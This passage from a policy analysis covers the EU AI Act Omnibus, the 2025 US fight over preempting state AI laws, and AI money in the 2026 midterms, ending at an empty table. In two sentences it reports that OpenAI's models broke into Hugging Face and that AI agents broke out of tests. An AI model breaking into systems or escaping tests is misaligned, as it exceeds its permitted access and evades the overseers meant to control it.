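A week before the Commission published the Code, more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) lists two model developers among them. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Mistral signed the Code that summer, so it was asking for a pause while preparing to comply.

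The Commission changed course on other parts of the Act that November, when it proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley, companies and governments had complained that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
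|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| National test programs for AI, known as sandboxes | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
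| **General-purpose models** | August 2, 2025 | **Unchanged** |
| **Commission's power to enforce those rules** | August 2, 2026 | **Unchanged** |

The Omnibus postponed none of the duties on general-purpose models. The rule on marking AI content, which affects chatbots and image generators, is separate from the model rules. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the original Act already included that grace period.

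Some of the reasons are practical. The model duties already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and developers had a finished Code to follow, so the complaint about missing standards did not apply to them. And the main political fight was over industrial products that other EU laws already cover. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Siemens wanted relief for these products, while Benifei warned that moving them out of the Act would split it into twelve separate sets of rules, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

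Technology companies lobbied on the wider Omnibus package, which also covers data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) traced many of its proposals to their requests. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Agence Europe, 2025) reports that the digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. That total covers lobbying on every digital law, so it doesn't measure how hard companies fought the rules for general-purpose models.

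From the other side, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained Brussels time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus should have fixed this.

The Omnibus slightly increased central control over general-purpose AI. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the Omnibus clarified the AI Office's power to supervise systems whose developer also built the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement and banking.

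Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to fix or withdraw them, and impose fines. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million cap.

The enforcement powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to act more forcefully. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

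## The attempt in Congress to block state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. This time the technology industry wanted the new rule, and people who favored regulation had to stop it. They succeeded on July 1, 51 days after the text became public, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Some opponents acted very late, including seventeen Republican governors who wrote to Congress four days before the vote.

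The ban would have covered nearly every kind of state AI law, including rules on deepfakes and hiring software, but it mattered a great deal for catastrophic-risk rules because New York and California were working on them. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act on June 12, while the U.S. Senate was still negotiating over the ban, and Wiener added safety rules to California's SB 53 a week after the Senate vote. Under the House's text, neither state could have enforced those rules until 2035.

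### A short section in a 1,037-page bill

The idea had been public for a year. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) traced it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would hold off on burdensome new AI rules and stop states from adding their own. He modeled it on a 1998 law that temporarily limited taxes on the internet. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, praised that law at a hearing on May 8, 2025, and asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period for AI. Altman wasn't sure what the phrase meant but said a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me", and the others agreed.

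Three days later Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text containing the ban. Under the text, no state or city could enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee approved it 29–24 on May 14 and rejected a Democratic amendment to remove the ban, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

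Putting the ban in a budget bill had two advantages for its sponsors. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, so Democrats could not block it with a filibuster. Republican leaders were also determined to pass the bill for its tax cuts, and a member who disliked one section would have to vote against the whole bill.

The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Leaders had finished the final version at 10:40 the night before, which left members eight hours to read it, according to *The New York Times*' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). The AI section was about 450 words long, and IAPP observed that taxes and spending drew far more attention than it did.

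On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, posted that she had not known about the section and "would have voted NO" if she had. Two days later she told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", as MeriTalk reported. The bill had passed by one vote, so a no vote from her could have defeated it at the time.

Greene's account is believable, even though the section had been public for 11 days and a committee had debated and voted on it. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had called it a "shocking surprise addition" and read letters from groups that opposed it. Another Democrat, Luz Rivas, had tried to strike it in the Rules Committee, and a third, Brendan Boyle, said he had raised it in the floor debate. Democrats were looking for things to attack, but Greene had little reason to search a tax bill for AI policy and seems to have relied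 on her party's leaders to tell her what was in it.

### Who objected, and when

The table counts days from May 11, when Guthrie released the text, to the Senate vote on July 1.

| Who | Action | Date (2025) | Day | Timing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports | Letters to the House committee | By May 14 | 3 at most | 0.06 at most |
| Democratic state legislators, led from Maryland and Virginia | Formal opposition | May 14 | 3 | 0.06 |
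| 40 attorneys general | Letter to Congress | May 16 | 5 | 0.10 |
| About 140 civil society groups | Letter to House leaders | May 19 | 8 | 0.16 |
| **House passes the bill** | | May 22 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Musicians', actors' and writers' groups | Letter to Senate leaders | May 23 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Greene | Post on X | June 3 | 23 | 0.45 |
| 260 state legislators | Letter to Congress | June 3 | 23 | 0.45 |
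| State and local government associations | Letter to Congress | June 26 | 46 | 0.90 |
| 17 Republican governors | Letter to Congress | June 27 | 47 | 0.92 |

AI safety groups were among the first to oppose the ban. They included Encode, which had co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit that attacked the ban before the committee had finished with it. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, also opposed it early, though most of its allies joined later. On June 27, Encode, Common Sense Media and more than 100 other groups, many of them small charities that work against trafficking or online abuse, asked senators to remove the section.

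The attorneys general had their own stake, because the ban would have taken away laws they enforce. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont led the letter, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, disagreed with his state's attorney general and supported a moratorium, though he wanted it to last only two to four years. The state legislators' letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized, had 130 Republican signatories, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

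Musicians and other creators made one of the better arguments against the ban. In the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), dozens of groups, including the Recording Academy and SAG-AFTRA, pointed out that Congress usually sets a federal minimum before it overrides state rules. The House had set none. Obernolte, the California Republican who did most to defend the ban in the House, conceded part of this when he told the committee that "no one wants this to go on for ten years" and that Congress should write a national framework. But the ban would have begun at once, and companies that liked having no rules would have had less reason to help Congress write any.

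Supporters replied that existing law would still apply. Thierer listed consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law among the remedies states would keep. This argument partly addresses the worry about everyday harms, but for catastrophic risks it has the same weakness as Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 appeal to criminal law.

Most of these opponents acted much faster than you would guess from their shares. The Republican governors have a share of 0.92, but they wrote 47 days after the text appeared, about as quickly as CalChamber's coalition moved against SB 1047. Their share is high because the whole process took only seven weeks. When a clause moves that fast, a group that needs a month to agree on a letter can end up sending it after the first chamber has voted.

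Greene was late for a different reason: the section was part of a very large bill about other subjects. Neither reason explains why the investors who fought SB 1047 were late, since that bill dealt only with AI and had been public for months before they objected. The federal case therefore shows that defenders of regulation can be late too, but not that industry was late in California for the same reasons.

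In both fights, though, organizations with permanent staff and an existing interest in the subject mobilized first. In California these were trade associations, and in Washington they were consumer groups and attorneys general. People for whom AI was one issue among many joined later.

Low odds of passage can't explain the late arrivals, because House and Senate leaders and the White House backed the ban from the start.

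### Bargaining in the Senate

The ban was vulnerable in the Senate because of the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike a section of a budget bill if it has too little to do with federal revenue or spending. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. House Republicans seemed ready to argue that conflicting state laws would hinder the government's purchases of AI systems, but that was a weak connection to the budget. On June 5, Cruz's committee made a stronger one by tying the ban to federal money.

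| Date (2025) | Version | Length | What a state that regulated AI would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | House bill | 10 years | The power to enforce its AI laws |
| June 5 | Senate Commerce Committee | 10 years | Federal broadband grants |
| June 27 | Version the parliamentarian allowed | 10 years | Access to $500 million in new funding |
| June 29 | Blackburn–Cruz compromise | 5 years | Access to the same $500 million |
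| July 1 | Senate vote | None | Nothing |

Under the June 5 text, a state that wanted grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The $42 billion program pays to connect homes in poorer and rural areas. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who called this a "really strange bargain" for legislators from rural districts. The change solved the procedural problem, but it was politically difficult because many of the states that most needed the money had Republican senators.

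The version that the parliamentarian accepted on June 27 reduced the funding at risk to $500 million in new money, according to News From The States. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, that would be about $9 million each, which California or New York could easily have given up. But the child-safety coalition argued that the federal government could also withdraw older grants from a state that took any of the new money and then broke the condition.

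Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator Cruz most needed to win over. Tennessee had a law protecting artists' voices and images from AI imitation, and Blackburn had said around the time of the House vote that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed its own protections. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on names, images and likenesses. Blackburn then dropped a plan to strike the section, Axios (2025) reported.

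The compromise made concessions to child-safety advocates and creators, two of the best-organized groups of opponents, but none to people worried about catastrophic risks, since the draft still barred laws that regulate AI models themselves. If the compromise had held, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been among its main targets.

The deal lasted about a day. Its new text required states to show that even the exempted laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios. Any law that restricts a company burdens it somewhat, so a developer could have challenged almost every child-safety law that the exemption was meant to protect. More than 130 groups objected on June 30. Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the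 whole section.

Conservative opponents of the ban had meanwhile appealed to Trump's supporters. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. This fits Schattschneider's account of how the weaker side in a conflict tries to draw in more people. Davis said he had texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral, while White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pushed for the ban. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it.

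The ban had more support than the 99–1 vote to remove it suggests. It had looked likely to pass days earlier, and Cruz was ready to defend it until Blackburn withdrew her support. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain from voting for it on the record, and at most one of them did.

Industry had fought hard for the ban, which Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. But the companies were not united. Amodei criticized the ban in a *New York Times* opinion article in June, arguing that AI was advancing too fast for it (Fortune, 2025). The companies also faced state officials defending their own authority, a kind of opponent they had not met in Sacramento. A ban on state laws takes power away from attorneys general, governors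 and legislators, who have offices, staff and party connections and did not need a donor to help them organize. Their opposition also protected residents who each had 25 cents at stake in a safety law.

### A defense bill and an executive order

In November 2025, House Republicans were considering adding a similar ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and on November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). This time opponents acted before any text was published. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), and more than 270 state legislators also objected that month. The defense bill that Congress published on December 7 left out the ban after opposition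 from both parties, according to Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned against the ban.

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which needed no vote. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding. Cruz's committee had tried to use the same broadband program as leverage in June.

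A president cannot repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued within days. But the order threatens states with lawsuits and lost grants, which can still change what they do. Hochul signed a weakened RAISE Act eight days after the order, though negotiations on it had begun earlier.

Colorado is a clearer example of a state retreating under legal pressure. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, which dealt with everyday harms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since Polis signed the original law but supported a federal moratorium a year later.

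In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override some conflicting state AI laws. EPIC responded during the comment period that the agency has no power to do this. Opponents have fewer chances to stop an action by the president or an agency than to stop a bill. They can object early, but there is no committee or floor vote to influence, so their remaining option is usually to sue after the government acts.

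### Earlier opposition in 2026

The next serious proposal came from two House members, Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had spoken against it. By mid-May 2026 the press had reported that the two were negotiating a bill that might block state laws, including those of California and New York. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, cited those reports in a letter against preemption that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Public Citizen and others were already collecting thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts, where they would put the most pressure on Trahan.

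Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. The 269-page draft would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it as a federal framework and asked for comments before the two introduced a bill.

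The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the same day. A group of 203 legislators from 42 states wrote against it on June 16, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). They argued that it would remove state protections without putting a federal framework in their place. A coalition of Massachusetts groups wrote to Trahan on June 17. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that more than 130 national and local organizations followed on June 18. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

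Opponents now start organizing before a text exists, but their reaction to a published text has not consistently sped up. State legislators took 23 days to produce a letter in 2025 and 12 days in 2026, while the big civil society letter took 8 days in 2025 and 14 in 2026. A discussion draft has no deadline, so there was less reason to hurry.

The same organizers have run the campaign from one attempt to the next, but the signatories have changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation assembled the state legislators' letters in both June and November 2025, but only 51 of the more than 260 people who signed the first also signed the second, according to StateScoop. As Olson's logic implies, the group already had contacts and arguments and could find new signatories within weeks of a news report. Supporters of preemption were organizing for the long term as well, partly through super PACs.

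Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The earlier opposition probably helped narrow the proposal, although industry's complaints and the difficulty of passing a 269-page bill may have mattered as much. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

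The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It leaves alone state laws that protect minors or regulate the businesses and people who use AI, so it would be much better than the 2025 ban for child-safety groups and for most of the attorneys general's work. The improvement is smaller for catastrophic-risk rules, because the California, New York and Illinois laws mostly cover those three areas. Unlike the 2025 ban, the bill offers federal duties in exchange. In June 2025 Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said there was room to debate that kind of trade.

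In November 2026, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed turning the ban into a "floor". States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law, which would override only weaker ones. Illinois's yearly audits might survive, depending on who decides whether a state law is more protective and how they compare different kinds of audits.

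## Campaign money in the 2026 United States elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes state AI laws, launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate voted 99–1 against banning such laws. It aimed to influence the Congress elected in November 2026, so it began raising money more than a year before anyone could introduce a bill there. Supporters of regulation formed a rival network within months and later outspent Leading the Future. The timing share is not meaningful for either side, because a group that acts before a bill exists would score below zero.

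### The industry's network

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It also wants to punish lawmakers who push state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the network (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

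Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm led the investors' campaign against SB 1047, gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The $75 million from these three households fits Olson's expectation that the members with the most at stake will bear a group's costs.

The founders of Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and supported friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Fairshake took credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio that year. It also spreads small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and raises its success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI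 lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Leading the Future also works with both parties, through one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

The rule d × q × L > C shows why campaign spending can be worthwhile when lobbying on any single bill would not be. In an invented example, a developer expects 40 AI bills over the next few years. Each has a 10 percent chance of passing and would cost the developer $20 million if it did. Cutting one bill's chance by a twentieth, from 10 to 9.5 percent, is worth $100,000, too little to justify a campaign. If defeating one sponsor frightens other legislators enough to cut the chances of all 40 bills by a twentieth, the defeat is worth $4 million to that developer and $40 million to ten such developers combined. Forty bills is a plausible number, since state lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI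 measures in 2025, according to Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*. But if the campaign angers people and makes bills more likely to pass, d becomes negative and the spender loses on every bill.

### The supporters' networks

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to Sledge. Brad Carson, who ran Americans for Responsible Innovation during the 2025 fight over preemption, leads the group. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and seeks support from both parties through a Democratic arm (Jobs and Democracy) and a Republican one (Defending Our Values). In July 2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support among conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

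Anthropic is the best-known donor to Public First Action. It gave the group $20 million in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, and its gifts had reached $40 million by the election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even with that restriction, the $40 million can cover the nonprofit's other work and free more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

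Two more groups joined later and took a harsher approach. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, partly from AI workers and teachers' unions, to make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it. In October it campaigned against candidates of both parties backed by the AI industry in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, announced $4 million in spending against Republicans.

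With a frontier developer among these donors, rich firms and their employees were paying for both sides, and the contest looked less like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics and more like interest-group politics. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, warns against letting companies fund safety efforts when they want to shape regulation in their own favor. That concern applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI's president, though the two want different laws.

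### Counting the money

A super PAC must report its donors and its spending on races to the Federal Election Commission. Many political nonprofits do not have to name their donors, so critics call their election spending "dark money". A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

Published totals differ widely because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what AI companies, executives and investors on all sides gave, while most other totals cover what super PACs spent on candidates. Some totals also include crypto. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports a total for the safety side alone.

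| Total | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over $520 million | Gallagher | Crypto and AI money together, probably including money not yet spent |
| $250 million | White | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from the AI industry to super PACs and nonprofits, as of late September |
| $79 million | Stan, from White's tracker | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
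| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Spending by AI-focused super PACs, as of November 6 |
| $48 million | Curi | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, as of mid-October |

Most of these figures are compatible. White attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, close to both trackers' totals. The AI industry gave about $100 million more than that. Two sums explain part of the difference: Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and Anthropic's $40 million went to a nonprofit that could not spend it on races. Nonprofit advertising, staff and state races could account for much of the rest, although the figures can't be reconciled exactly from public filings.

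Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the groups that favor regulation. By Olson's logic, the industry side would likely spend more. But a developer and its staff funded part of the pro-regulation effort, so it was not simply a campaign by the general public.

The sums that political groups advertise are a poor guide to what they spend. Leading the Future advertised $125 million in early 2026. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and held a little over $20 million, together less than half the advertised amount. Brockman had also withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million.

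### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, announced his run for the US House in October 2025, the same week as Wiener, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Hochul had not yet signed his bill. Bores was running in New York's 12th District, a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan where the June 2026 Democratic primary would in effect choose the winner.

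Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its affiliates were running ads against him by February, and the ads mostly left out AI. Public First spent about $15 million in his favor, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower combined total for the two networks, $21.3 million, perhaps because it leaves out allied groups. By either count, the race accounted for about two fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

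Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member. Leading the Future had helped keep a prominent author of AI safety law out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin therefore called the result "hardly a win" for the network.

Bores lost even though his supporters outspent the network by nearly two to one, so money alone can't explain his defeat. The attack may still have hurt him, or the wealthy outsiders on both sides may have put voters off. The race was an ambiguous warning to other legislators. Sponsoring a frontier bill could bring an $8 million attack, but allies might spend even more in defense, and the seat could go to someone with similar views.

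Sledge suggests that this race made the industry less publicly visible. By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

### November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Press reports put that spending at $4.8 million, and federal filings show $3.2 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

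The table follows Gage's record and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats. It lists every general election target of the two harsher groups.

| Group | Position | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Graham (R), Aaron Flint (R), Laurie Buckhout (R) |
| Public First | Backed Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Wiener | None named |
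| Public First | Backed Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | None | All six |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | None | All five |

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance could claim eleven wins out of eleven, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they targeted only ten people. Party explains the results in the table better than AI money does. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th District, Public First and Leading the Future backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, whom Leading the Future supported, won. The only results in the table that ran against the Democratic trend were Ricketts's victory and the defeat of Jimmy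 Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Gomez's defeat is the best evidence that attacking AI money can work, but it is only one race.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These widely quoted results mostly concern crypto. Much of the losing money came from a $64 million crypto campaign that failed to keep Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio. AI groups spent much less on close races, so their record is weak evidence of whether a larger effort would have won.

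### Did voters choose on AI?

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites pre-election polls in which AI looked like a minor issue. When a *New York Times*/Siena poll asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, compared with 22 percent who named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

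Most of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can name only one top issue but can call many things a major factor. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. Their caution is more credible because Hendrycks's organization sponsored SB 1047 and would have gained from a stronger claim.

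The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim also thought that industry super PACs had "fallen flat", that members of Congress would fear them less, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

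Others gave AI more weight. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) described anger at the technology industry as a strong theme in the voting. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed to Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Texas governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on new data centers, and to Brown, who called Husted "the face of data centers". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also partly credited voters' worries about AI for Democratic victories.

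Hashim's judgment fits the evidence best, because Democrats gained almost everywhere. The examples of Hinojosa and Brown would be stronger evidence if Democrats who ran on AI had done better than similar Democrats who did not. However, Transformer, which published Hashim's analysis, is not a detached observer, because its reporting on Leading the Future reportedly helped stir up the OpenAI staff who opposed Brockman's donations.

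Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI when they opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building data centers in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A data center places a large, visible burden on the people who live near it, so they have reason to organize without a donor's help. Rules on catastrophic AI risk have no such natural constituency, so votes against data centers are weak evidence that voters want those rules.

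Catastrophic risk came up in some campaigns. One ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligent AI, won a Senate seat. The two largest networks, Public First and Leading the Future, mostly avoided the subject and used voters to send a message to politicians. They had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely left out AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*.

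### Lobbyists

Registered lobbying on AI also grew before Congress had settled on a bill. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, according to Moore. That was 26 percent of all registered federal lobbyists and 168 percent more than in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or business associations.

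Moore also gives a larger figure from House records, 6,110 in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. The counting method must be different, perhaps including the same person once for each client. Both series show rapid growth, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' findings on Congress. But Public Citizen's count also includes people who worked on autonomous systems and data centers, and only some of the rest would have dealt with catastrophic-risk rules.

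Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle, though the companies also lobbied on many other subjects. Safety groups could outspend the industry in elections, but they had a far smaller everyday presence in Washington.

### Deterrence and backlash

Early campaign money is supposed to discourage bills that nobody has written yet. This effect would be hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. Leicht wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that it was as easy to describe Congress as "paralysed by fear" of the industry's spending as to predict a public revolt against AI. Leicht thought that both forces were real but worked at different speeds, and that advocates should prepare for the period just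 after the midterms.

The backlash is easier to document. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to donate. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions. Other donors told Curi that they feared industry money would silence candidates. Truman's theory of competing waves predicts this reaction, which resembles counteractive lobbying except that the donors were responding to a threat to future bills.

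Leading the Future also lost support among its own donors. Brockman withdrew the second $25 million partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the money for regulation was not a reaction to the industry's network. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy, had funded AI safety groups for years, and the summer's incidents of AI agents breaking out of tests gave donors a new reason to act. But Public First formed well before those incidents, so the industry's network better explains why it started.

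By autumn Leading the Future's threat had lost much of its force. Hashim and Irwin found that the group had spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a House member who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The group's opponents were meanwhile trying to create a deterrent of their own. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance said success would mean that candidates who took AI money and opposed real regulation lost, and that people clearly understood the money as a central cause. Deterrence depends on what politicians believe, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate what their money achieved. After the election Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and pointed to 2028.

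## What the cases share and how far the pattern predicts outcomes

Organized opponents were rarely late. In five of the six main legislative fights, a group with permanent staff publicly opposed the legislation early. In the sixth, in New York, the first opponent is unknown. Those who joined late were mostly investors, politicians and national governments, and some of them achieved nothing.

| Case | First opponent on record (timing share) | Main late opponents (timing share) | What opponents removed | Result |
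|---|---|---|---|---|
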